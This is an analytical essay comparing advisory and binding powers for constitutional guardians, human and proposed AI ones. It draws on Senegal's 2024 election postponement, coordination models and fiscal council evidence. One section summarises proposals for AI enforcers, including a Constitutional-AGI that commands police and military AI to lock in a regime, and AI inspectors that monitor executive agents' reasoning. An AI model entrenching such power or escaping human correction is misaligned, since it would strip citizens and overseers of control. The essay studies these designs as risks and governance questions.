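# Advisory and Binding Powers for AI Constitutional Guardians

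## What a constitutional guardian is and how much power it can hold

A constitutional guardian is a body that checks whether a government's acts comply with its constitution or another higher law. Constitutional courts are the best-known example. Parliamentary committees, auditors-general (the heads of independent state audit offices) and fiscal councils (independent bodies that assess public budgets) check governments against narrower sets of rules. When they find a breach, some of these bodies have only an advisory power to publish the finding, which has no legal effect by itself. Others have a binding veto and can stop the act or make it void. Several researchers have described AI systems that would do a guardian's work. The powers they assume for such systems range from giving legislators a score they may ignore to commanding the police and the army.

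### A postponed election in Senegal

On 3 February 2024 President Macky Sall of Senegal decided to postpone the presidential election due on 25 February. Two days later parliament backed him with a law moving it to 15 December. The research institute ISS Africa noted that this extended his presidency by nearly a year. Opposition members of parliament appealed on 8 February to the Constitutional Council, an independent body that interprets the constitution and ensures its application, according to JURIST's *Senegal Constitutional Council overturns decision to postpone upcoming presidential election* (2024). On 15 February the Council annulled both the law and Sall's decree. Nobody can appeal against its decisions, allAfrica reported.

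If the Council could only have published its opinion, it would have reached the same conclusion for the same reasons, but the law would have stayed in force. Sall would have remained in office until a December vote unless he changed his mind, parliament repealed the law, or protesters and neighbouring states pressured him into abandoning the delay. Any of these was possible, since protests had already begun, but everyone who wanted the election on time would have had to work against a valid law.

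The actual ruling put that burden on the president, who could keep the delay only by defying the Council. The next day he pledged to hold the election "as soon as possible" (Adé and Newuh 2024, *Senegal*).

By the time of the ruling, the authorities could no longer organise a vote for 25 February (Agenzia Fides, 2024), so the annulment removed the December date without putting a workable one in its place. Bordoni (2024) reported in *Senegal's top court rules election delay unlawful* that ECOWAS, the main West African regional bloc, therefore called on the authorities to set a new date. A guardian with only a veto can void an act but cannot perform one, so it has nothing to strike down when a government breaks its constitution by failing to act, for instance by never calling an election.

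### Constitutional review and the counter-majoritarian difficulty

The Council was carrying out constitutional review, the checking of laws and official acts against the constitution. Specialised high courts usually do this after a law has passed. Parliaments also do it beforehand, through committees and legal staff who read bills while members can still change them. The two stages catch different problems, and many get past the earlier one. In 2024 Italy's Constitutional Court issued 417 decisions, and 132 of them (32%) found a national or regional law unconstitutional. Corazza, Bresciani and colleagues report these figures in *Unconstitutionality Prevention in Bills* and call them a problem of democracy, because the court seems to invade the space of the legislature.

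The American legal scholar Alexander Bickel coined the term "counter-majoritarian difficulty" in his 1962 book *The Least Dangerous Branch* for the problem that unelected judges can overturn the decisions of elected officials. If a government draws its right to rule from the will of the majority, a court that strikes down a majority's law needs some other justification for its power. The arguments for and against judicial vetoes are mostly about whether such a justification exists.

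Senegal shows why the difficulty is hard to apply mechanically. Parliament had voted for the delay, so formally the Council overruled an elected majority. But allAfrica reported that the law passed after opposition members had been ejected from the chamber, and the law postponed the vote in which the whole electorate could have replaced its president. Someone who cares about majority rule can reasonably side with the Council here and may still object when a court strikes down an ordinary tax or welfare law that parliament passed after a full debate.

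The difficulty applies much more to the power to defeat a decision than to the power to criticise one. A body that only publishes its views leaves the final decision to elected officials, even if its members are unelected experts. The philosopher David Estlund makes a similar point with what he calls the expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of thinking that knowing better than other people gives someone the right to command them. An advisory guardian claims knowledge of the constitution, and giving it a veto adds a claim to authority.

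### The powers in order

Several powers lie between publishing findings and a final veto. The table orders them by how hard they make it for a government to get its way after an adverse finding. The last column gives the default outcome if nobody acts after the guardian reports its finding.

| Power | Who must act next | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a finding | Anyone who wants the act stopped: parliament, litigants, voters | The act goes ahead |
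| Require an answer | The government, which must follow the finding or publicly state why not | The act goes ahead, and the government has failed in its duty to answer |
| Refer to a court, or sue | The court | The act goes ahead unless the court stops it |
| Delay for a fixed time | The government, which can amend, withdraw or wait | The act stops, then goes ahead when the time runs out |
| Block, subject to override | Elected officials, through a set procedure | The act stays stopped |
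| Block finally | Those who can amend the constitution | The act stays stopped |

Lawyers call the duty to answer "comply or explain". It takes away the government's easiest response, which is silence, and gives opponents a stated reason to attack, but it does not block the government's decision. Had Sall owed the Council only an explanation, he could have written one and kept the December date.

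A guardian that can go to court does not have to wait for somebody to complain. In Senegal, five days passed between the decree and the opposition's appeal, and the Council then took another week. A guardian with the right to sue could have filed on the first day, which might have saved the original election date. The court still makes the binding decision, so this power lets the guardian act quickly and on its own initiative but gives it no authority over the government.

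The strength of suspensive power, the power to delay an act, depends on the act. A month's delay has little effect on a new tax law, but a long enough delay amounts to a veto of any act tied to a date. Sall's decree, for example, came 22 days before the election it postponed. If a guardian had immediately suspended the decree for a month, the election would have kept its original date, which fell before the suspension ended.

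An override lets elected officials set aside a guardian's block, and its effect depends on how hard the procedure is. If a simple majority of the Senegalese parliament could have restored the December date, the majority that had just voted for it could have done so within days. A requirement of two-thirds, or of a fresh vote after a general election, would have been much harder to meet. Constitutional lawyers call review "weak-form" if ordinary legislation can answer it or set it aside, and "strong-form" if it cannot. Weak-form systems differ in whether the law stays in force in the meantime. A UK court that finds a statute in breach of human rights can issue a declaration of incompatibility, which leaves the statute in force until Parliament changes it, whereas a block with an override takes the law out of force until the legislature restores it.

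Even a legally final block depends on other people obeying it. The Council commanded no soldiers, and its ruling worked because the president accepted it. Every human guardian with a veto relies on others in this way, and the possibility that they will refuse limits the guardian's power.

The main difference between a warning and a block is the default, meaning whether the act goes ahead if nobody responds. Suppose a guardian would make the same finding under either power. Let *w* be the probability that somebody stops the act after a warning, and *o* the probability that elected officials override a block. The act is stopped with probability *w* under a warning and 1 − *o* under a block, so replacing a warning with a block raises the probability of stopping it by 1 − *o* − *w*. This difference is zero when *w* and *o* add up to one, which happens when politicians fight over every finding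 until the stronger side wins, whatever the default. When a finding attracts little attention, *w* and *o* are both close to zero, so the choice between a warning and a block almost always determines whether the act is stopped. The same applies to false alarms, in which the guardian finds a lawful act unconstitutional. If nobody notices the mistake, a warning does no harm but a block stays in place.

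### Proposals for AI guardians

The fullest account of an AI that enforces a constitution comes from "AGI and Lock-in", a paper on how institutions might last for a very long time. In it, Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do) could let a set of values or goals persist indefinitely. They call a feature of society locked in when its long-run form goes from very uncertain to much less uncertain.

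*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, restates the argument as a series of steps. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to aim to enforce it. To give the AGI the means to do so, the power either lets it run the country or designs all police and military AI systems to obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build disloyal systems, and consult the "Constitutional-AGI" when a dispute arises. The power also stores copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted.

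Forethought compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* summarizes the essay and adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive. This power exceeds anything in the table, because a final veto issued by judges works only if officials obey it, and in this design the officials are machines that the dominant power has built to obey. Forethought describes these steps to show that a regime could make itself permanent, not as advice on protecting a democracy, though it thinks some treaties enforced in the same way would benefit both parties.

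Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, starts from the opposite fear, that an American executive staffed by AI will escape its checks. His model is the Inspector General Act of 1978, which placed independent inspectors inside federal agencies to report illegal activity to Congress. Because Congress had no means of hiring and managing the inspectors, it left that to the executive they were supposed to watch. Fisher argues that AI inspectors would need no such management and that both branches could vet them for impartiality. They would read every input and output of the executive's AI agents, along with the agents' written reasoning. If they found unconstitutional behaviour, Congress could quickly suspend payments for the agents' computing power. The inspectors could only report, and the executive could carry on until Congress voted.

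Fisher also wants every AI the government uses to refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers must, and to follow the courts' reading of the constitution. This would reverse the default, because an unconstitutional order would fail as soon as someone gave it, without a vote in Congress or a ruling in the particular case.

A purely advisory system already exists as a prototype. Corazza and colleagues built a tool that estimates the risk that an Italian bill is unconstitutional and shows the estimate to the bill's proposer. The bill goes ahead unless the proposer changes it. The tool finds the ten past Constitutional Court rulings most similar to the bill, and the risk score is the share of those that contain a finding of unconstitutionality, with closer matches counting for more. The score therefore reflects how the court treated similar subjects, not whether the bill itself breaks a rule.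 The retrieval is also still weak. On ten test bills, the best method found about half of the rulings that an expert had listed as relevant. Even a better score would not stop every bad bill, because Corazza and colleagues note that proposers sometimes deliberately write a clause that conflicts with the constitution to expose a gap in the law.

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Constitutional Adjudication*, which compares practice in the European Union, the United States and several Arab states, also proposes limiting AI to an advisory role, in this case advising judges. AI systems would search precedents and flag inconsistencies in the case law, and only human judges would interpret the constitution.

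Lucas Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, sits between these positions. In his scheme, registered AI systems could prove that a directive conflicts with their recorded commitments, and the proof would trigger a mandatory human review. He describes this as "not a vote or a veto". The power to block a command comes instead from a time limit. If nobody confirms a command within 72 hours, it becomes void automatically, even if no guardian has found anything wrong with it.

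None of these papers proposes an AI that would check the acts of every branch of government, publish its findings and have no further power. The Italian tool comes closest, but it checks only bills and sends its findings to the people who wrote them.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) tests whether a superintelligent system with binding authority over a limited field meets six conditions that political theorists and AI researchers set for such a body, including accountability and the ability of the governed to correct it. The system fails four. Better design might repair two of these failures by limiting the system's scope and making the arrangement more resilient. The other two are more fundamental. Citizens could not follow the reasons for the system's decisions, and they would live under a power they could not effectively contest, even if it never misused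 that power.

Rost argues that democracies can safely delegate to courts and central banks because the people who delegate can watch them, judge their record and take the power back, all of which assumes minds of roughly comparable ability. The result applies to a system far more capable than the people it governs, so it is a weaker argument against a system nearer to human ability. It is also weaker against a system that only advises, since citizens can ignore advice they do not understand. *Law at the Speed of AI (2026)* raises a legal doubt about whether a constitution that gives responsibilities to human office-holders permits core government functions to pass to autonomous systems that nobody can meaningfully oversee. That doubt would apply directly to an AI that blocks government acts, but mostly not to one that publishes opinions.

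### What the comparison has to measure

Finding out whether an advisory AI guardian would do most of the good of a binding one requires comparing two guardians that differ only in their power. Both must review the same acts and make the same mistakes. If one is more accurate, the comparison mixes the effect of the veto with the effect of better judgement.

A guardian's benefit should be measured by the number of unconstitutional acts, weighted by seriousness, that a government abandons, corrects or has overturned because of it. The baseline is the country's existing courts, auditors and press without an AI guardian, because many breaches would fail anyway. In an invented example, the existing bodies would stop 40 of 100 serious breaches, adding an advisory guardian would raise the total to 70, and adding a binding one instead would raise it to 80. The advisory guardian would then stop 30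 extra breaches to the binding one's 40, or three-quarters of the benefit. The same calculation with real numbers would show the actual share.

A binding guardian also has drawbacks. Its false alarms can stop or slow lawful acts, and, though unelected, it can overrule elected bodies even when it interprets the constitution correctly. Bickel's difficulty concerns the second drawback, which greater accuracy does not remove. A binding guardian gives power to whoever trains or controls it. An advisory guardian has some of each drawback, because a government may drop a lawful plan to avoid a bad headline.

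Deterrence makes both sides harder to count, because a minister who expects an adverse finding may never propose the measure, and no record of rulings will show it. The 132 Italian decisions of 2024 cover only laws that reached the court, not what drafters removed beforehand. Human guardians also differ in more than their power. Courts wait for cases and hear both parties, while a fiscal council chooses when to publish and works mostly with forecasts, so a gap between their records may come from the kind of dispute each one handles. The clearest evidence comes from places where one body has held different powers over the same kind of act.

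## How a published finding can change what a government does

After a finding is published, the act stays in force until the government abandons it or someone else stops it. Publication can change what a government does in four ways. Voters may learn of the breach and punish the government at the next election. Opponents, officials and citizens may learn that others also know of the breach, which lets them act together. Courts, legislatures or lenders may respond with their own powers. Officials may also avoid a breach because they expect it to be exposed.

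### The government's choice

Suppose a government has begun an unconstitutional act and a guardian has published a finding against it. Let *G* be the government's gain from carrying on, *S* the cost of a sanction, and *p* the probability that the finding triggers that sanction. A government that weighs costs against gains drops the act if

*p* × *S* > *G*

If several sanctions are possible, the expected losses from each add up. *S* covers everything the government would lose, including the gain itself if the sanction takes it away. *G* is the gain to the people making the decision, which may have little to do with the harm they cause. For example, a minister might sign a contract that costs the public millions and gain only a donor's gratitude.

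A government would face some sanctions even without a guardian. If the sanction has probability *p₀* without the finding and *p* with it, the guardian changes the outcome only when *p₀* × *S* is smaller than *G* and *p* × *S* is larger than *G*. The guardian therefore makes no difference to a breach that nobody would punish even after the finding.

### Voters who learn of a breach

Beetsma, Debrun and Sloof (2017), in *The Political Economy of Fiscal Transparency and Independent Fiscal Councils*, modelled how a fiscal council can influence a government through voters. In the model, an incumbent party and a challenger compete for office. Voters care about competence, which is how many public goods a party can provide with given resources, and "congruence", which is everything else that draws them to a party, such as shared ideology. They cannot observe competence directly, so the incumbent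 borrows and spends more before an election to look competent. Voters expect this, so the extra spending does not help the incumbent, but the debt remains. A council gives voters a clearer picture of competence, which removes much of the reason to borrow. If voters care only about competence, debt falls, and both the voters and the incumbent are better off.

The result can reverse when congruence matters. In the model, debt also rises because a party that expects to lose office spends now and leaves its successor to repay. If a council shows voters that a popular government is less competent than they thought, the government's chance of re-election falls and it has more reason to spend. Beetsma and colleagues find that a council lowers debt when the incumbent's electoral advantage lies within a certain range and can raise it otherwise. They therefore recommend pairing councils with formal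 limits on borrowing.

The version published five years later, *The political economy of fiscal transparency and independent fiscal councils* (2022), keeps the main result that clearer signals about competence raise debt if the incumbent has a large enough electoral advantage and reduce it otherwise. But a better chance of observing the debt itself, which lowered borrowing in the 2017 version, makes no difference in the later one. The predictions evidently depend on details of how the election is modelled, so these models are better for showing how publicity could fail than for estimating how often it does.

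A constitutional guardian faces the same problem with congruence, since voters who feel close to a governing party may excuse its breaches. Suppose a finding moves 3 of every 100 voters from the government to its main rival. This cuts the government's lead by 6 points, which is enough to remove a government that was 4 points ahead but not one that was 15 points ahead. Voters also have only one vote to judge everything a government has done, and may have to wait years to use it. Studies of municipal audits in Brazil have tested whether voters punish the misconduct that auditors report.

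### Citizens and officials acting together

Many sanctions require several people to act at once. A single official who refuses an unlawful order usually loses her job and changes nothing, while a whole ministry that refuses can stop the order. Each official may already know that the order is unlawful, but she doesn't know whether her colleagues agree and would join her.

*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) models this problem with a ruler and a population of citizens. In each period the ruler divides a fixed sum between the citizens and himself. Each citizen then decides whether to protest. Protesters suffer a personal loss whatever happens, and the ruler falls if their number reaches a threshold. With 100 citizens and a threshold of 30, anyone who expects the other 99 to stay at home gains nothing by protesting, because one protester cannot bring the ruler down. If everyone expects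 this, nobody protests and the ruler keeps the whole sum.

Fearon is among the theorists who doubt that publicity is enough. He proves that a ruler can keep the money without facing protest even when every citizen can see exactly what the ruler gave to everyone. The ruler may instead share the money because citizens would otherwise protest, but this is no longer possible if each citizen can see only his own share and small protests go unnoticed. Publicity therefore makes resistance possible, but whether citizens resist depends on what they expect of one another.

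Fearon (2011) argues that the electoral calendar and known electoral rules can help citizens coordinate protest when a ruler suspends elections or blatantly rigs them. Everyone knows when the next vote is due, so cancelling it alerts the whole country at once, and citizens can treat it as the moment to protest. Most breaches of a constitution are less obvious. If a government extends an emergency decree a little further each month, reasonable people will disagree about when it became unlawful, and a guardian's finding could give them a common date.

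Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, examined what a body must be like to influence behavior when it has no enforcement power. Their model has two buyers and a seller who may break his contracts. One buyer's refusal to trade for a period is too weak to deter him, but a joint boycott is strong enough. Although both buyers see everything the seller does, each judges it by private standards, so neither can tell when the other would call something a breach. An institution then classifies the seller's actions as breaches or not. If both buyers follow its classification, they boycott at the same time, so the seller keeps his contracts. Hadfield and Weingast note that the buyers could equally be citizens and the seller a sovereign.

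The institution in this model is close to a purely advisory guardian, because it only classifies conduct and leaves the punishment to others. Its classifications must be public, clear and stable, and it must reason neutrally, explain its reasons and hear evidence from the people affected. The buyers must also know that they are both following the same institution. This limits the room for doubt, because a buyer who is fairly sure how the institution will classify an act must also be confident that the other buyer and the seller expect the same result and know that she expects it too.

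Someone must therefore be able to settle ambiguities definitively, a role that Hadfield and Weingast call authoritative stewardship. A court usually has this role by law, but an advisory guardian has to earn it. If the government's lawyers publish an opposing opinion and half the civil service follows it, coordination can fail even though the guardian's reasoning is better.

The buyers must also want to take part. A boycott is costly, so a buyer will join, even when someone else is the victim, only if the institution's standards protect what she cares about often enough. The same is true of anyone else whose help is needed to punish violators: they must benefit from the arrangement. Hadfield and Weingast, like the other doubters, conclude that formal legal institutions and a code are not sufficient.

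*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem between groups with different interests. In its game, two groups can hold a ruler to the constitution if both resist whenever he violates the rights of either. The ruler can prevent this joint resistance by wronging only one group and sharing the gains with the other. If a guardian published a clear finding in such a case, the favoured group would agree with it and still not resist.

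One theory of judicial review holds that governments obey courts, which control neither the budget nor the army, because they fear what the public would do if they didn't. According to this theory, a ruling gives people reliable information about a breach that is easy to get, and it is public enough to help them act together. Each unpopular ruling that a government obeys strengthens the expectation that it will obey the next one. If the theory is right, courts owe part of their authority to their ability to inform the public and help it act together, which an advisory guardian could also have. The rest comes from law, since judges, police officers and banks stop treating an annulled act as valid even if nobody protests.

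The best evidence on coordination comes from international election observers, who can report on an election but cannot annul it. Protests after elections are more likely and last longer when observers publish a negative report, according to *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2014). This fits the theory but isn't conclusive, because observers write negative reports mostly about bad elections, which would probably have led to more protests anyway.

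The same article makes a point about honest governments. In new democracies, losing parties often allege fraud whatever happened, so a leader gains little by running a clean election. Credible observers can discredit false complaints as well as support true ones. In terms of the government's choice, suppose that a lawful government still faces the sanction with probability *q*. Obeying the law then saves it only the difference, and the condition becomes

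(*p* − *q*) × *S* > *G*

A guardian can strengthen the incentive to obey by raising *p* when the government breaks the constitution or by lowering *q* when it doesn't. False alarms weaken the incentive because they raise *q*. If a guardian condemned lawful and unlawful acts at the same rate, *p* and *q* would be equal and its findings would give the government no reason to change its conduct, however widely newspapers reported them.

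### Courts, legislatures and lenders

A published finding can also give someone who already has the power to impose a sanction a reason to use it. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, described how the US Congress relies on this when it supervises government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, members of Congress inspect a sample of an agency's decisions themselves. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress creates rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions and complain to the agency, the courts or Congress. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because other people do most of the searching and legislators spend their time on cases that matter to somebody.

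A constitutional guardian would look for breaches itself and then alert others. Interest groups complain about decisions that hurt their own members, so a breach that does a little harm to millions of unorganised people may never produce a complaint. A guardian that reviews every act would find it. Its warnings may also be more informative. A company that loses a licence is likely to protest whether or not the decision was lawful, but a guardian with no stake in the outcome has less reason to exaggerate.

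The response to an alarm is much less certain than the alarm itself. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that political scientists had explained the institutions through which legislators control agencies but knew far less about when individual legislators step in. They noted that these institutions sometimes work only because a legislator does so. Each legislator has reason to leave the job to others, because she would give up her own time for a benefit that everyone shares. Members of the governing party have another reason, because they would be exposing their own side's breach.

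Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on how agencies behave, although he considers Congress poorly designed for holding them. Scholars disagree about whether such oversight is enough. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one group that assumes expert officials systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up, and another that assumes oversight largely solves this problem. A guardian's finding would help with the first group's worry, since legislators would no longer depend on the agency's own account, but it would not give them a motive to act.

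Courts respond only when somebody sues. A published finding makes suing cheaper, because the claimant's lawyers can start from the guardian's reasoning and evidence. A judge may also give weight to an independent opinion. Lenders can act without any formal procedure. An investor who reads that a government has hidden part of its deficit can ask for a higher interest rate the same day to protect her own money. She has no financial reason to react when a government bans a newspaper, unless she thinks the ban makes repayment less likely, so lenders mainly help a guardian that checks fiscal rules.

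### Officials who expect exposure

All the sanctions described so far can work without anyone imposing them, if officials expect them. In Fearon's model, citizens with only a rough idea of the ruler's conduct sometimes have to rebel to deter misconduct, which is harmful even when it succeeds. Elections let them avoid this. Everyone sees the result, and a ruler who loses steps down because he knows that refusing would bring people onto the streets. Fearon counts this as a gain for society as a whole.

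A published finding can also restrain officials inside a ministry. An official who signs an unlawful order can normally say later that she thought it was legal. This excuse is much weaker once an independent body has published a finding against an identical order, so she may ask for legal advice or refuse to sign. She need not know exactly what the punishment would be. Cautious officials may hold back more when they cannot predict a penalty than when they can calculate it and decide to accept it.

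Whether a government expects to be exposed depends on how often the guardian checks its actions, which is why researchers in Indonesia varied the chance that auditors would check village road projects. Its expectations also depend on what happens if it backs down. If ministers can drop an unlawful act after a finding without consequences, they lose nothing by trying it.

### An ordinary breach in numbers

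Take a minister who awards a road contract to an ally without the open competition that the constitution requires. The contract is worth 10 units to her. These are invented figures for the sanctions she might face, with the costs in the same units:

| Sanction | Cost to the minister | Chance without a finding | Chance after a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court annuls the contract | 20 | 5% | 30% |
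| Parliament opens an inquiry | 30 | 2% | 10% |
| She loses her seat at the next election | 100 | 1% | 5% |

Without a finding, her expected loss is 1 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.6 units, so the contract leaves her 7.4 units better off. After a finding, her expected loss rises to 6 + 3 + 5 = 14 units, more than her gain of 10. She cancels the contract, even though the most likely outcome was still that she would keep both it and her seat. Several fairly weak sanctions can be enough to stop an ordinary breach.

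Whether she would have avoided the breach in the first place is a separate calculation. Suppose she loses 2 units through embarrassment if she cancels the contract after a finding, and the guardian reviews half of all such contracts. Going ahead gives her an even chance of losing 2 or gaining 7.4, an average gain of 2.7, so she goes ahead and cancels if the guardian notices. To deter her, the guardian would have to review about 79% of contracts, the point at which her average gain reaches zero. If she lost nothing by cancelling, she would go ahead even if the guardian reviewed 99%. Under these figures, publicity is good at correcting breaches but rather poor at preventing them.

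### An attempt to stay in power

Now suppose a president whose term is about to end plans to cancel the election. He values staying in office at 1,000 units. If protesters or disobedient soldiers force him out, he loses the office and also goes to prison, which he counts as a further loss of 500. He would lose 1,500 in total, so he gives up the plan only if the probability of removal exceeds 1,000 / 1,500, or about 67%. At 30%, the highest probability in the minister's table, his expected loss is 450, far less than the 1,000 he gains by staying.

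The penalty beyond losing office has a large effect here. If failure meant only that the president had to leave, he would lose only the 1,000 he stands to gain, so he would go ahead unless removal were certain. The same is true of a president who expects to go to prison even if he leaves on time, because failure adds nothing to his punishment.

Several channels are also weaker. Cancelling the election prevents voters from punishing the president at the polls, and a president who can cancel a vote may already control the legislature. That leaves the courts, if soldiers and officials obey them, and people acting together. Coordination can produce the very high probabilities the condition requires, because people are more willing to act when they expect more others to join. A finding might raise the chance of removal from 10% to 80%, which would raise the president's expected loss to 1,200 and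 persuade the president to back down. If people still expect one another to stay at home, the chance stays at 10%. The guardian has little control over which of these happens.

A faction that could win a fight may not care about the finding even if everyone else does. Fearon illustrates this with a model by the political scientist Adam Przeworski, in which two parties can either hold elections or try to seize power permanently. Suppose fighting destroys 20% of the value of governing, and one party controls the army and has a 90% chance of winning. For that party, fighting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the full value, so it prefers elections only if it expects to win at least 72% of them. Fearon rejects the model as an explanation for elections, since tossing a coin would share out power just as well, but the comparison still describes the choice an armed faction faces. Publishing a finding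 changes that choice only if it makes soldiers less willing to fight.

Reducing the gain may therefore do more than raising the chance of a sanction. Econlib quotes Weingast as writing that "all successful constitutions lower the stakes of politics", partly by restricting what governments may decide. If holding office were worth 300 units to the president instead of 1,000, and prison still meant a loss of 500, the threshold would fall to 300 / 800, or about 38%. An advisory guardian is more likely to succeed in a country where a politician who loses an election loses her job but keeps her freedom and fortune.

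### Conditions for the channels

Free media matter most to voters and to people who want to act together. Voters need to hear about the finding. People who want to act together also need to know that others have heard about it, so a report on the evening news helps them more than the same report in thousands of private letters. A government that controls the broadcasters can suppress both kinds of knowledge. It has more difficulty keeping a finding from courts and lenders, since the finding may need to reach only one claimant's lawyer or a few investors.

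The audience must also believe the guardian. If government supporters regard it as an opposition body, only people who already opposed the act will believe its findings, and officials can't assume that their colleagues accept them. A record of ruling against both sides and clearing acts that critics called unlawful would help, as would published reasons that outsiders can check.

For a published finding to change what a government does, somebody must be able and willing to impose a sanction. In 2025 the US administration withheld funds that Congress had approved, despite findings by Congress's audit office that this was unlawful. Even an accurate and widely read finding may be ignored if the legislature is loyal to the government, the courts lack jurisdiction and no election is due.

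Finally, the finding must come before the harm is complete. A guardian that reports a week after the police have deported someone, or after a city has demolished a protected building, can at best contribute to a remedy or deter the next case. Delay can also make a guardian look more effective than it is, because the government gives up less by complying as the act nears its end. A ministry that ends an unlawful surveillance programme after collecting all the data it wanted has followed the finding, but the finding has prevented almost none of the harm.

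## Fiscal councils and the Congressional Budget Office

Fiscal councils have nearly the same power over budgets that an advisory guardian would have over constitutional questions. They check whether a government's plans and results fit its fiscal rules, which are lasting numerical limits on deficits, debt or spending, and publish what they find. At the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one such rule and 54 councils were operating, more than twice as many councils as in 2010, according to *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025). The IMF also counts the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, as a fiscal council. Like other councils' findings, the CBO's estimates have no legal effect by themselves, but Senate rules can turn them into an obstacle that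 a simple majority cannot remove.

### What councils produce and who must respond

According to the European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025), the median fiscal council in the European Union has 6.5 staff and a budget of about €900,000, though Spain's has 67 staff and Germany's only one. Five EU councils produce the economic forecast on which the government bases its budget, and another 14 endorse someone else's forecast. In every member state except Poland, whose council was due to start work in January 2026, a council checks afterwards whether the government kept to the national fiscal rules. Slightly more than half the councils analyse whether public debt is sustainable in the long term, and only a handful base their assessments on estimates of what individual policies cost.

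Councils address their reports to the finance ministry, parliament and the press. About a third of the EU councils appeared before parliament at least four times in 2024, and a quarter were not invited.

A fiscal council can have binding power over one product and advisory power over another. Belgian law requires the government to use the economic forecasts of the Federal Planning Bureau, one of the country's two councils, but lets it replace the Bureau's budget forecasts with its own without giving a reason. The government mostly follows both. Its budget forecasts stay close to the Bureau's, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which relies largely on what the councils themselves reported. This is not a clean comparison of binding and advisory power, because a government that must start from the Bureau's economic forecast will probably reach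 a similar budget forecast anyway.

If a council finds that the government has broken a fiscal rule, the government usually has to do no more than reply. Only a court can annul a budget, as happened in Germany in 2023. Horvath (2018), in *EU Independent Fiscal Institutions*, therefore counts any public reply or policy action linked to a council's statement as a response, even if the government rejects the advice. By that standard a council can succeed without changing any budget, so the studies that measure budgets are more useful for judging an advisory guardian.

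### Evidence across countries

In *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2018), Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues tested whether councils improve government forecasts and compliance with fiscal rules. They used 27 EU countries, which have reported their forecasts in a comparable form since 1999. For each country and year, they subtracted the result, as estimated a year afterwards, from the forecast made a year ahead, so a positive number means the government was too optimistic. They then compared years with and without a council in the same country, after allowing for whatever affected all countries in a given year. Their 2019 journal article has the same title and draws on the same IMF dataset.

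Governments with a council were less optimistic about growth by 0.34 percentage points. They were also less optimistic about the primary balance, the budget balance before interest payments, by 0.74% of GDP. Both margins of error were wide enough to include no effect. The evidence was somewhat clearer that primary balance forecasts had smaller errors in either direction. They were closer to the truth by about 1.1% of GDP, about two-thirds of the average error, but this result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. Growth forecasts were no more accurate.

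Beetsma and colleagues attribute the difference to competition among forecasters. Many organisations forecast growth, so a government forecast that is far from the others already stands out. But the government knows far more than anyone else about its own budget. If they are right, an advisory guardian is most useful where the government would otherwise be the only source of information.

The researchers measured compliance as the distance between a fiscal rule's limit and the actual figure. Countries with a council did better by about 1.1% of GDP on deficit and spending rules taken together. The average country in the data missed its deficit rule by 0.9% of GDP, so an effect of this size would matter if councils caused it. Debt rules showed no improvement. Debt builds up over decades and reacts to recessions and interest rates, which a government cannot quickly offset. When the researchers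 also allowed for errors in the budget forecast, the effect of a council was no longer statistically significant. They take this as a sign that councils work largely through better forecasts, since a government that plans with realistic numbers is less likely to overshoot.

Two later studies used similar methods. Capraru, Georgescu and Sprincean's *An evaluation of IFIs impact on EU countries budget deficits* found that fiscal councils were associated with smaller deficits in the EU between 2000 and 2019, in both older and newer member states. Romania's fiscal council, which has an interest in the result, published the paper. *Do institutional aspects shape the effectiveness of independent fiscal institutions?* (2023) examines which features of a council matter, not only whether one exists. It uses a spring 2022 survey in which 30 institutions in 26 EU countries described themselves. For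 2000 to 2021, it gives each country a compliance score made up of one yes-or-no mark for each of the EU's rules on the deficit, debt, the structural balance (the budget balance adjusted for the economic cycle) and spending. It also compares countries with stronger and weaker fiscal rules. This design could distinguish well-protected councils from nominal ones, but it depends on councils judging their own position accurately.

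### Why the association may not be causal

Two-thirds of the 39 fiscal councils in the 2016 IMF dataset started work after 2007, during or after the global financial crisis, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the economic recovery. Suppose a banking crisis pushes a country's deficit to 6% of GDP, the government creates a council, and the deficit falls to 3% as the economy recovers. Comparing the deficit before and after would make the council look responsible for the fall. Beetsma and colleagues reduced this problem by controlling for the state of the economy and the level of debt, but no set of controls captures everything that ends a crisis.

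Comparing each country with itself over time controls for lasting differences between countries, such as a long tradition of cautious budgeting, but not for changes within a country. If voters elect a government determined to cut the deficit, and it both creates a council and cuts spending, the council and the cuts will appear together in the data even if the council had no effect.

Researchers can sometimes solve this with a variable that affects whether a country has a council but has no other influence on its budget. Beetsma and colleagues considered several, including euro membership and the share of old people in the population, and found none suitable. EU law made many countries create councils they might not otherwise have wanted, but this is not a clean natural experiment because the same reforms tightened fiscal rules and EU supervision at about the same time. Beetsma and colleagues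 also tried separating these councils from those that countries created on their own initiative, but the sample was too small to give reliable results.

The 2025 IMF paper has a different problem. Alonso and colleagues scored the design of fiscal rules and the quality of councils, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the two scores. However, some of that correlation is built into the measure, because the score for fiscal rules includes points for having a council that monitors the rules and for that council's independence. They also found that advanced economies with stronger deficit rules overshot their limits by less, but this is little evidence about councils in particular.

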